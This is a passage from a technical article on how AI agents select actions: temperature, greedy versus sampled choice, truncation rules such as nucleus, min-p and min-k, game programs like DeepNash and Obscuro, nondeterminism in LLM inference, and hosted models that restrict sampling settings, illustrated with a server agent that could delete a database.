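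Here B is the largest cost gap between actions at one decision, E measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the teacher's, w is the share of training examples that each combination of evidence receives, and δ allows for errors in the teacher's scores. The first term is the cost added by drawing at random. The paper's task, monitoring influenza, has four optional kinds of evidence and so at most five decisions. At T = 0.1 and B = 1, the first term is about 0.8 units of cost.

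The corresponding limit for greedy selection has no such term, but it multiplies the copying error by a larger factor, at least ten times as large with five decisions. With the same T and B, the greedy limit is lower only if E is below about 0.0002. An error that small is hard to achieve because the teacher has evidence that the copy has not yet obtained. Copying errors affect a greedy agent more because, near a tie, a slight error can change which action ranks first. Both limits describe the worst case, so they don't show which rule does better in practice.

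### A path that is safe only without random steps

Cliff walking is a textbook problem about an agent that has to allow for its own random actions. The agent crosses a grid four rows high and twelve columns wide, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

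The agent explores with epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1 and learns the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each square s. Two standard methods differ in a single term of the update:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next square. Q-learning adds the value of the best action in that square, whether or not the agent takes it. SARSA adds the value of a′, the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes random. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, which are the five things the update uses.

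Q-learning learns the path along the edge. But while the agent still explores, it moves at random on one step in ten, and one of the four directions leads over the cliff. This gives it a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the ten edge squares, so roughly one in five attempts to walk the edge ends in a fall. At 100 points per fall, the agent loses about 2.5 points on average at each edge square, or 25 over all ten, while the detour adds only four steps. SARSA's values include these falls, so it learns the longer path through the upper part of the grid. During training it earns more reward than Q-learning, although Q-learning's path is better without random steps.

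The amount of exploration can change which action is best. *On-Policy Learning*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives the values of two first moves in a small grid world where going up leads towards a square in which random steps are very dangerous:

| Learning method | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
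| SARSA, 10% random steps | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
| SARSA, 20% random steps | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |

The textbook recommends SARSA for an agent that will keep exploring in the real world, such as a robot that may pass the top of a staircase. Q-learning may be better if engineers train the agent offline and then deploy it without exploration.

A policy can therefore be safe under one selection rule and unsafe under another. An operator who tested the Q-learning agent greedily on the cliff would see it reach the goal in 13 steps every time. With 10% random steps and the same values, the agent would fall off the edge about once in five attempts. The values would not reflect this risk, because Q-learning would still rate the edge path at −13. SARSA's path is much safer with random steps and completely safe without them, although without them the agent takes four more steps than necessary. A safety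 test therefore applies only to the combination of network and selection rule tested, and raising the temperature afterward requires a new test.

### Reducing the noise as training proceeds

If ε gradually decreases to zero during training, Q-learning and SARSA both end up on the edge path, and neither falls off. The agent explores less and acts more greedily as it learns.

The probability of a random choice, ε, has to shrink towards zero slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely. Setting ε = 1/t on the t-th visit to a situation works, because the expected number of random choices there, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. With ε = 1/t², that number never exceeds 1.65, so the agent may never try some actions.

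Software for continuous motor commands often kept the action noise constant throughout training. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) compared constant noise with noise that shrank to zero, using four learning algorithms and six simulated control tasks. They also varied the type and size of the noise and repeated each combination 20 times, for 14,400 training runs. Shrinking the noise generally improved the learned policy and made results more consistent between repetitions. Larger noise usually made the agent visit more of the possible states, but in most tasks this didn't help.

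The type of noise could determine whether the agent learned anything. In one task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. Using energy lowers the score, so an agent that hasn't yet reached the top may learn to do nothing. Hollenstein and colleagues compared noise drawn afresh at each step with noise that changes gradually. They scaled the noise so that either type, controlling the car without a learned policy, scored about −30. Even so, training could succeed with one type and fail with the other. Independent noise tends to cancel out between steps, whereas gradual noise pushes the car in one direction long enough to get it rocking. The best type and size of noise depended on the task, so the study offers only rules of thumb as a starting point. All of its tasks were simulated, so a bad random action couldn't damage anything.

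### Language-model agents that explore too little

Software usually samples a language model's tokens, but the agent still tries few different actions if a familiar one has nearly all the probability.

Schmied and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons, each with its own unknown average reward (a multi-armed bandit problem). With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%, and the models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they tried about 25%. "Greedy" in the paper's title means favouring the best button among those already tried. This is a property of the policy, so it is separate from the software's choice between greedy selection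 and sampling.

The largest model often failed to act on its own correct reasoning. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest one. It worked out the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In another 58% of those cases, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if the reward was low.

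Training the smallest model by reinforcement learning on its own reasoning raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 points. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time it tried a new button raised the share from about 50% to 70%. The largest gain came from having the agent try every button once at the start, after which the 27-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as UCB. So the model could use information about the buttons fairly well, but it didn't collect enough.

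These models were small even in 2025, and 50 presses is a short test, especially with 20 buttons, but research from 2026 has found similar behaviour in other settings. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents delegate work to one of two peers over 50 rounds, and repeated this 30 times. UCB mostly chose the better peer and occasionally checked the other. The language-model agents tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Averaging over the runs would hide this. If an agent chose the better peer all 50 times in half the runs and never in the other half, its average would be 25, the same as for an agent that split its choices evenly in every run.

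*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three environments before they received a task. Current models explored poorly, which could make them less successful at the task than if they had started it directly. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that training is partly responsible, because developers typically optimise agents to finish a given task in as few interactions as possible. It concludes that too little exploration limits what agents learn about their environment more than memory retrieval failures do.

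Weak exploration also limits further training. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that an agent struggled for this reason in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts contain the same mistake and earn the same reward, none scores above average and the model learns nothing about the task from them.

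Raising the temperature makes an agent's choices more varied, but it also makes every action in the tail more likely, including ones the agent has already found to be bad. Having the agent try each action once is a more systematic way to explore, if every action is safe to try. On a live server, trying each action once would delete the customer database within the first six decisions, so an engineer would have to use a copy of the server or leave F, the deletion, off the list.

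## Drawing only from the most probable actions

Top-N truncation keeps only the N most probable actions and picks randomly among them. It is the same as greedy selection when N = 1, and its renormalised form is the same as full sampling when N equals the number of actions. For values in between, the agent's behaviour depends on N and on how the software draws from the remaining actions.

### Sorting, cutting and drawing

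The software keeps the N most probable actions and draws one of them, either uniformly or after renormalising their probabilities. With N = 3, the server agent's command A has a 33.3% chance under the uniform draw and 50.5% under the renormalised one. Raising the temperature evens out the three remaining probabilities while D, E and F stay excluded, so a renormalised draw at a very high temperature is practically uniform.

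With the values from earlier (10 for A down to −500 for F), the uniform draw averages 9 and the renormalised draw 9.3, compared with 3.8 for full sampling and 10 for greedy selection. Nearly all of the improvement over full sampling comes from removing F. If instead every mistake counts equally and the probabilities are the true chances of each command being the right one, the renormalised draw is right 36% of the time, full sampling 33% and the uniform draw 30%. In this example, uniform truncation prevents the rare disaster but causes more ordinary mistakes than full sampling.

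Choosing uniformly among the top N actions makes more sense when the policy's ranking is more reliable than its probabilities. For example, reinforcement learning can push one action's probability close to 100% even when two others are almost as good. Sampling from the renormalised probabilities would then nearly always pick that action, which doesn't help an operator who wants variety among the three.

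A robot's continuous commands can't be listed and ranked, so the closest equivalent to top-N truncation is to limit the random noise added to them. For instance, the noise can be redrawn whenever it exceeds two standard deviations, which rules out the most extreme 5% or so of commands.

### Where a fixed number of actions fails

In a clearer situation, the server agent might give its six commands probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.005, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001. A uniform top-3 draw then executes the third command a third of the time instead of once in 200, a 67-fold increase. Two times out of three, the agent takes an action that its policy gave a probability of 2% or less. A renormalised draw raises the third command's probability only from 0.500% to 0.503%. This is far less harmful than the uniform draw, but the cut still leaves in an action that the policy had nearly ruled out.

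The opposite problem arises when many actions are about equally good. Suppose the agent has to choose one of 20 storage servers for its archive and gives each a probability of about 5%. Top-3 truncation discards 17 of them because of tiny differences between logits. If a company runs hundreds of copies of this agent, they will all send their archives to the same three servers.

No single N suits both situations. Several rules therefore let the number of remaining actions depend on the probabilities or logits.

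### Cuts that adapt to the distribution

The simplest is a probability threshold, which keeps every action a with

p(a) ≥ ε

With a threshold of ε = 0.03, the server agent keeps A, B, C and D in the usual situation and only A in the clearer one. The threshold needs a fallback, because if 40 actions were equally probable, each would have a probability of 0.025 and none would remain.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, fixes the total probability that has to remain. It goes down the ranking and stops at the smallest k for which

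p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≥ P

With P = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps A, B and C, because A and B total only 0.76 and C brings the total to 0.91. In the clearer situation it keeps only A, and among the 20 storage servers it keeps 18. A weakness is that it keeps implausible actions when the plausible ones total less than P. If one action has a probability of 85% and a hundred others have 0.15% each, nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 keeps the first and 34 of the others.

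Min-p avoids this by comparing each action with the most probable one. It keeps an action if

p(a) ≥ m × p_max

where m is a number between 0 and 1. With m = 0.1 the cut for the server agent is at 4.6%, so A to D remain. With the hundred implausible actions the cut is at 8.5%, and only the top action remains. On a flat menu min-p keeps everything. The top action always passes, so min-p needs no fallback.

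Two other rules work on logits instead of probabilities. Top-nσ keeps an action if

z_a ≥ z_max − n × σ

where z_max is the highest logit and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits. For the server agent σ is about 1.39, so with n = 1 the cut is at 2.44 and A, B and C remain. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, object that σ depends on every item in the vocabulary, including the many that have nothing to do with the situation. The server agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose the designer adds four useless commands with logits of −6, each with a probability of about 0.0025%. They raise σ to 4.1 and lower the cut to −0.27, so all six original commands remain, including F, which deletes the database.

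Ding and colleagues propose min-k, which looks for a sharp drop near the top of the ranking. It sorts the logits from highest (l₁) to lowest (l_V), calculates

w_i = (l_i − l_{i+1}) / (i × (l₁ − l_V))

for each rank i, and cuts after the rank with the largest w_i. Dividing by i gives drops near the top more weight. With logits of 5, 4.9, 4.8, 1, 0.5 and 0, the largest w_i is at the drop from 4.8 to 1, and min-k keeps three actions. A fallback ensures that at least τ / (l₁ − l_V) actions remain, rounded down. It matters when all the logits are close together and there is no clear drop. The paper's default is τ = 3.

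For the server agent, min-k is equivalent to greedy selection. The drop from A to B is only 0.43, but the larger drops further down count for less because min-k divides each drop by its rank. The method therefore keeps only A, even though B has a 30% probability.

This table lists the commands each rule keeps, if the software applies the temperature before it cuts:

| Rule | Usual situation (T = 1) | Usual situation (T = 2) | Clearer situation (T = 1) |
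|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Threshold, ε = 0.03 | A to D | A to F | A |
| Nucleus, P = 0.9 | A to C | A to E | A |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | A to D | A to F | A |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | A to C | A to C | A |
| Min-k, τ = 3 | A | A | A |

At T = 2, the threshold and min-p both include F again, so the agent deletes the database almost 5% of the time, as it would without any cut. Top-3, top-nσ and min-k keep the same commands as before. For min-k, Ding and colleagues prove that temperature never changes the position of the sharpest drop, because dividing all the logits by T shrinks the gaps and the overall range by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover the fallback, which would keep more actions as the range shrinks. This doesn't affect the published algorithm, which calculates the cut from the original logits before applying the temperature.

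An engineer can get the same protection with any of these rules by truncating before applying the temperature. If the software applies a nucleus of 0.9 to the original probabilities, it keeps A, B and C, and no temperature can restore the other three. An operator comparing two systems that both use "min-p 0.1 at temperature 2" therefore has to know which step each system applies first.

### The dispute over min-p

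Most of the evidence on adaptive cuts is about the quality of generated text, where each "action" is a single token. It has little direct bearing on agents, but it shows how hard it is to tell whether one cut is better than another.

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed min-p because it is hard to get text that is both good and varied from nucleus sampling, particularly at high temperatures. They concluded from human ratings that min-p "consistently" scored higher than nucleus sampling. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

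Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the paper's data and disagreed. The paper had left out the raters' scores for text from plain temperature sampling with no cut, which were a third of all the scores collected. Nguyen and colleagues added them to a results table after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the omission.

The re-analysis compares min-p with nucleus sampling and with plain sampling, on quality and on diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. All twelve tests use the settings intended to produce varied text. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level. But with twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46% even if min-p has no advantage. After a standard correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, min-p is significantly better in only one test, for quality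 against plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

In the original paper, Nguyen and colleagues combined all the settings in one test, including some that used nucleus sampling with P = 0.1. At that value, only the top token remains whenever its probability is at least 10%. They described the low-diversity settings as "quite experimental".

The corrected tests refute the claim of a consistent advantage, but they don't show that min-p is no better than the others. Min-p's average score was higher in all twelve comparisons, and five of the differences were significant before the correction, when fewer than one would be expected if there were no real difference. But the twelve tests reuse scores from the same min-p texts, so if those texts happened to score unusually well, several results would have been raised together. Min-p most likely has a small advantage or none.

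Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study. They raised P for nucleus sampling to 0.9 and 0.95, applied temperature before truncation instead of after it, and had people rate one complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Schaeffer and colleagues read the new data as further evidence against min-p. Min-p scored higher than the other methods in some high-temperature settings, but it scored worse there than it did at lower temperatures. Someone who wants the best text would therefore choose a lower temperature, where min-p has no apparent advantage.

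Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the methods on GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths problems. They used models from four families and varied the temperature from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, with six settings for each type of cut. The best of 100 settings will usually beat the best of ten by luck alone, so a method can look better only because it has had more tuning. When each method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p performed about as well as the others. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts, a rerun in the standard format put min-p ahead on two of twelve models.

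Unequal tuning may also have affected the original paper's tests in which a language model judged pairs of texts. According to the re-analysis, min-p had about twice as many settings to choose from as nucleus sampling and about ten times as many as plain sampling. The original paper also reported the better of two results for min-p and the worse of two for nucleus sampling. All of these win rates were between 50% and 52.1%, so the choice of result mattered about as much as the choice of method.

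In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) says the project began with a doctoral student who had tried for three months to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that all the methods were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. Schaeffer and colleagues lean towards the first conclusion but say it needs more research.

### Min-k and very high temperatures

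The case for min-k is strongest at temperatures that few people would use. Ding and colleagues tested several cuts on four sets of reasoning problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K were:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-20 | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Nucleus, P = 0.9 | 76.3 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 0 |
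| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

At T = 1 the methods are within about two percentage points of each other. At higher temperatures top-20 collapses, which illustrates the problem with uniform draws. It keeps the same 20 tokens at any temperature, but a high temperature makes their probabilities nearly equal, and in a maths problem most of the 20 are usually wrong. Nucleus sampling and min-p fail because they keep more of the tail as the temperature rises.

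Min-k may stay stable at T = 10 because it often keeps only one token, in which case temperature has no effect. That would protect accuracy, but the high temperature would then add little variety. The comparison also tests each competing method at only one fixed setting, so it doesn't address the objection about tuning that Schaeffer and colleagues raised against min-p.

Ding and colleagues also asked four native English speakers to compare 200 pairs of texts, one produced with min-k and the other with top-nσ. The raters preferred min-k in 75 pairs and top-nσ in 67, and called 58 ties. The difference isn't statistically significant, since a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time if people had no real preference. The raters often disagreed with each other. These results give little reason to choose one method over the other for text quality, and the raters didn't compare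 min-k with min-p or nucleus sampling.

### Thresholds in poker programs

Games provide better evidence about whole actions, because each move has consequences and the final score is objective. Programs for games with hidden information usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy is often mixed, meaning that the player deliberately chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In a large game, a program can only approximate the equilibrium, and the approximation leaves small probabilities on moves that have zero probability in an exact solution.

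In game research, thresholding means setting small probabilities to zero and renormalising the rest. Purification goes further and reduces the strategy to one action or a few. Sam Ganzfried, Tuomas Sandholm and Kevin Waugh studied both in a 2012 paper. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, writes that adjustments of this kind have significantly improved the performance of poker programs.

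Ganzfried's article describes Claudico, a program that played 80,000 hands of poker against four leading professionals in 2015. Claudico used larger thresholds in later betting rounds because its strategy had been calculated from fewer samples of those rounds, which made the probabilities less accurate. The exception was the fourth and last round, where Claudico calculated a more exact strategy during play and used no threshold. An engineer could do the same with other agents by using a larger threshold where the policy has had less training.

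Claudico lost to the professionals by 732,713 chips, or about nine chips a hand. It didn't also play without the thresholds, so the match doesn't show what effect they had. One hand shows that a program can still make random choices that a threshold on its actions doesn't affect. Claudico had prepared responses to only a limited number of bet sizes, so when an opponent bet an amount in between, it chose at random which prepared size to treat it as. In this hand, a draw with a probability of about 3% made it treat a raise as a call. It then misjudged how many chips were at stake and folded a strong hand after putting in about three-quarters of its chips.

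### Rare blunders in Stratego

DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and can't see the types of the opponent's pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) found in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash's policy often gave a small probability to clear blunders that would lose a winning game. This happens because a softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero.

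A game can last 2,000 moves, so these small chances add up. A program with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each of its 1,000 turns would blunder once per game on average. An opponent who knows about the problem can avoid fights and shuffle pieces around until the program errs.

When DeepNash plays, it first removes every action below 3% and renormalises. If no action reaches 3%, it leaves the policy unchanged, so the flattest distributions get no protection from this step. It then rounds. Starting with the most probable action, it rounds each probability up to the next sixteenth and stops once the total reaches 1, discarding whatever is left. (When it sets up its pieces before the game, it uses thirty-seconds.)

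For the server agent, the threshold removes E and F and leaves A to D with 47.4%, 30.9%, 15.5% and 6.2%. Rounding up to sixteenths gives A 8/16, B 5/16 and C 3/16. These add up to one, so D drops out despite passing the threshold. The agent then picks A, B or C with probabilities of 50%, 31.25% and 18.75%, close to those of a renormalised top-3 draw.

Perolat and colleagues limited the cuts because opponents can exploit a policy that is too deterministic. DeepNash still played unpredictably after the cuts. In one published position it had three possible moves, and it can produce billions of different starting arrangements.

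They also applied the threshold and rounding in the last phase of training, so the network learned to estimate how good each position was for a program that played with these cuts in place. This addresses the mismatch in the cliff-walking example, where values learned under one selection rule were misleading under another. Applying the cuts throughout training would limit what the agent could learn, because it never learns anything new about an action it can't take.

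DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on an online platform, which put it in third place there. That result is for the whole program, so it doesn't show how much dropping low-probability actions helped. A former world champion who tested successive versions found that an obvious mistake occasionally remained above the probability threshold and could decide a game. The developers therefore added a separate check that used the network's estimates of each position to reject such moves. The check changed fewer than 1.5% of the program's turns.

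### At most three moves in Fog of War chess

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Obscuro searches for a mixed strategy, which gives each move a probability, then samples from at most the three most probable moves. It samples from more than one only if it judges the strategy safe, which roughly means that the strategy guarantees a result at least as good as the value the program had estimated before the turn.

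Zhang and Sandholm had Obscuro play 1,000 games against a copy without these limits. The copy could randomise among all "stable" moves, however many there were, and even when the strategy didn't seem safe. Obscuro won 662 games, drew 79 and lost 259, a score of 70.2%. Zhang and Sandholm also tested three improvements to the search by switching each one off separately, and the full program scored between 53% and 58% in those tests. The limits on choosing a move after the search therefore made more difference than any one of those improvements.

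The experiment removed the three-move limit and the safety condition together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The opponent was also a copy of the same program and made no attempt to learn Obscuro's habits. A match against the top-ranked human player is a better test of whether an opponent could learn and exploit those habits, because the player could study the first ten games overnight before playing ten more. Obscuro won 16 of the 20 games. The limited randomness was no obvious handicap, but one night with ten games is still a weak test of whether somebody could learn to exploit Obscuro.

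### Harmful actions above the cut and useful ones below it

Truncation ranks actions by probability, which was a reasonable guide to quality in these games because training had rewarded winning. But an agent's policy may give a high probability to a harmful action. If that action remains after the cut, renormalising divides the discarded actions' probability among the remaining ones, so the harmful action becomes more likely than under full sampling. Drawing uniformly from the remaining actions increases the probability of the lowest-ranked one most.

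The tail can also contain the safest action. Top-3 truncation stops the server agent from deleting the database, but it also removes E, doing nothing, which has a probability of 2%. Stopping or asking for help may be rare in the training data even though it is sometimes the right response. If so, the agent would never do either after a cut, but occasionally would under full sampling. An operator who has a list of these actions can exempt them from the cut. Ding and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in text, where a correct but obscure answer may be so improbable that any cut removes it.

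As with greedy selection near a tie, a slight change in the policy can greatly change the agent's behavior if it moves an action across the cutoff. Suppose the third and fourth actions have probabilities of 11% and 10%, and the fourth is harmful. If retraining swaps these probabilities, the chance of harm under a uniform top-3 draw rises from zero to one third. An operator who tested the agent before retraining would have seen no harm, however many times they ran it.

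### Cutting token by token

A language-model agent normally applies the cut to each token, so an improbable command remains possible if all its tokens pass. DeepNash has a simpler version of this problem because it chooses each move in two steps, first a piece and then a square. With a 3% threshold at each step, a piece with a probability of 3% can still move to a square with a probability of 3%, although the full move has a probability of only 0.09%. A piece with a probability of 2.9% and only one legal move can't move, even though its move is over 30 times as probable as the first.

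The gap grows with the number of tokens. If a harmful command has ten tokens, each with a probability of 20% and ranked third at its position, the whole command's probability is about one in ten million, but renormalised top-3 truncation makes it more likely. Nucleus sampling has the same effect. With P = 0.9, each cut can raise a remaining token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.9, so a 20-token command that passes every cut can become about eight times as probable as under full sampling.

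When an agent writes a command token by token, truncation can also come too late to prevent a harmful one. Suppose the agent has already written "delete", and the next token has to name a target. If truncation removes "database", the agent still picks something to delete from the remaining targets, which may include the backups. To truncate whole commands, the software would have to generate several, estimate the probability of each and discard the improbable ones before executing one.

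## Repeatability for operators and predictability to opponents

An operator investigating an accident wants to reproduce the agent's actions. An opponent in a game, or someone attacking a computer network, wants to predict its next action. An agent that chooses randomly can be repeatable, because software can replay its random draws exactly, while a greedy language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt.

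### Repeating, replaying and foreseeing an action

An agent is repeatable if the same input always leads to the same action. It is replayable if the operator can reproduce a past run from a log. It is foreseeable if an observer without access to the log can predict its next action.

An operator can replay a sampling agent's choices even though an opponent can't predict them, because computers normally draw pseudo-random numbers. A generator starts from a number called the seed and calculates a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the server agent meets the same full disk three times and its generator produces 0.80, 0.31 and 0.62, so it selects C, then A, then B. An operator who logged the seed can rerun the agent and get C, A and B again. An attacker who knows the policy but not the seed knows only that A has a 46% chance each time.

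| Setup | Same input, same action? | Can the operator replay a run? | What can an observer foresee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, identical arithmetic every time | Yes | Yes, without a seed | The action |
| Greedy, on a shared server | Usually | Not reliably | Usually the action |
| Sampling, secret seed in the log | No | Yes | Only the probabilities |
| Sampling, same seed at the start of every run | Yes, at the same step | Yes | The action, after watching one run |
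| Sampling, no record of the seed | No | No | Only the probabilities |

To replay a run, the operator has to restore the seed, the network, the temperature, the observations and whatever the agent's tools returned. A test of a possible fix can go wrong if the changed agent makes one extra draw, because every later random number then goes to a different decision. Engineers can avoid this by calculating a separate seed for each step from a secret key and the step number, so that step 12 uses the same random number in both runs.

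The seed also has to be hard to guess. If the software takes it from the clock in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the hour the agent started has only 3,600 seeds to try. After watching ten of the server agent's choices, the attacker could usually rule out all but the right one. A cryptographic generator with a long secret seed prevents this, and the operator can still replay the run.

### Why a greedy language model gives different answers

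Setting a language model's temperature to 0 normally means greedy token choice, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why it often does not.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

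The software that calculates a language model's output avoids operations whose order depends on which of the graphics processor's cores finishes first, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. For these calculations, Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence.

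The order of the additions changes because a server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for one request. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and then adds up the partial sums. No information leaks from one user to another, but other users' traffic affects the rounding of everyone's logits.

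These rounding differences are tiny, so they change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The server agent's top command leads by 0.43 in logits, which should be ample. But a long text has many places where a near-tie can occur. If rounding changes the choice at one token in a thousand, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one change. The changed token then becomes part of the model's input, which shifts all later probabilities and makes further differences between the texts more likely.

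Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text occurred only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time.

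This experiment does not measure how often such changes in wording would change an agent's action. Both descriptions of the birthplace are correct. An agent that writes a page of reasoning before a short command might likewise issue the same command after 80 different versions of the page, or the command might change too.

A replay that uses the logged seed can still differ from the original run because of rounding. If a different batch size moves the boundary between commands A and B from 0.4600 to 0.4601, a random number between those values selects a different command in the replay. That would happen in about one draw in 10,000, and in a long text one such draw is enough to make the replay diverge from the original.

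### The price of identical arithmetic

Thinking Machines' solution is to make the calculations batch-invariant, meaning that the additions for one request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. For most operations, the software can use one method for all batch sizes, even where another would be faster. The company's matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed this way.

Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant. With a long text, the software has to divide the work among cores to be fast enough. It usually splits the work into as many equal parts as it needs, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, giving three of 256 and one of 232, so the divisions fall in the same places however busy the server is.

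With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one graphics processor took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines had put little work into optimising it. An operator might use the slower software for a safety test or an accident investigation and the faster software for everything else, but the tested agent and the deployed one would then differ slightly in their rounding. A replay also needs the same hardware and software versions, since either can change the arithmetic.

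Identical arithmetic can also help in training. In reinforcement learning, one program often samples the actions while another updates the network, and the two round numbers differently. The network therefore learns from actions drawn from a policy slightly different from the one being updated. In Thinking Machines' experiment on maths problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical results, and also when a standard statistical correction was applied.

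### Hosted models without sampling settings

Operators who use a model through its developer's servers may be unable to choose the selection rule. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p (nucleus sampling) or top-k to a non-default value. Claude Sonnet 5 does the same. The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many companies' models, describes the same restriction on temperature and top-p for Claude Fable 5.1.

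Anthropic had started restricting these settings earlier. Its 2025 *Release Notes* state that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts temperature or top-p but not both, and Anthropic applied the same rule to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company now recommends guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt. It adds that a temperature of 0, which some developers used for determinism, "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. This fits the findings on batch size.

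OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't adjust the sampling of either model. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but developers have to turn off reasoning to set the temperature.

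OpenAI restricted some earlier models in a similar way. In the company's forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message showing that GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only 1. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user posted a table that lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when the reasoning effort is "none".

OpenAI's rule also stops developers from requesting token probabilities, so an operator has to run the agent repeatedly to find out whether a command was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than a harmful one.

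Some operators may not notice that their setting has no effect. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores the removed settings for this model. A developer who sends a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter therefore gets no error and may wrongly believe the agent chooses its tokens greedily.

These restrictions apply to tokens. Operators can still control the choice between whole actions by having their own software make it. For example, the software can ask the model for a probability for each of six commands and then apply any of the selection rules. The probabilities the model writes down may differ from how often it would have chosen each command itself. Operators who need control over the tokens can run an open-weight model on their own machines.

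### How consistently agents act at temperature 1

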